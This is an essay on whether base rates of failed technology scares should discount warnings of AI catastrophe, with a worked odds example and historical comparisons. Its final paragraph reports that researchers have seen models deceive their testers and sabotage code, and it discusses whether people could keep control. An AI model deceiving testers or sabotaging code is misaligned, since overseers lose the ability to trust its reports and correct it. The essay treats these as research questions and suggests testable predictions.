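Sceptics often respond to warnings of AI catastrophe by citing a base rate. People have feared many new technologies, and humanity has survived all of them. Those who take the warnings seriously usually reply that AI is different in kind, because no earlier technology could plan, deceive or improve itself.

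Some critics object that nothing could ever refute this answer. A believer can reply that a superintelligence would be too different for any past case to apply, and that enough intelligence would find a way around any obstacle, such as the need for factories or human help. If today's models behave well, the believer can say that the danger lies with later ones. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet contributed to economic growth, so reasoning about a machine that does not yet exist should be even less reliable.

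Defenders of the warnings reply that knowing how AI could automate intellectual work can count for more than a weak comparison with past technologies. Nobody could have explained how electricity or television would automate all intellectual work, and neither did. It is much clearer how AI might, because developers are training it to do that work. On this view, past technologies are a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor one to what it will eventually be able to do or whether people could keep control of it.

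The two sides disagree largely about how often false warnings have come with a convincing mechanism, which nobody has counted. Suppose 2% of comparable warnings have come true, which is odds of 1 to 49. If a true warning is 20 times as likely as a false one to come with a mechanism this convincing, the odds rise to 20 to 49, or a 29% chance that the warning is true. If it is only twice as likely, because clever people can invent a plausible mechanism for almost anything, the chance is 4%.

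Even the 2% depends on the choice of comparison. Past predictions of human extinction necessarily have a success rate of zero, because nobody would have been left to record a success. The other human species that met modern humans, such as the Neanderthals, all went extinct, although we are not certain that modern humans caused it. Neither group resembles AI closely enough to settle what the figure should be. The record of financial crises doesn't support scepticism about the warnings either, since the claims that failed there were mostly assurances of safety.

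The critics are right about warnings that make no predictions until the final disaster, but people can check parts of some warnings. Rutherford's doubts about nuclear power were reasonable until physicists measured the neutrons from uranium in 1939, and after that the long record of failed hopes hardly mattered.

The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe rests on at least three claims: AI will become capable enough to overpower people, it will pursue goals nobody intended, and precautions will fail. Researchers have already seen small versions of unintended goals in models that deceive their testers or sabotage code. They have much less evidence on whether such behaviour would survive in a far more capable model, or whether people would notice it in time. Developers could make the argument easier to refute by saying in advance which test results would change their minds. For example,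 before training the next generation of models, they could publish a prediction of how often those models will deceive their testers.
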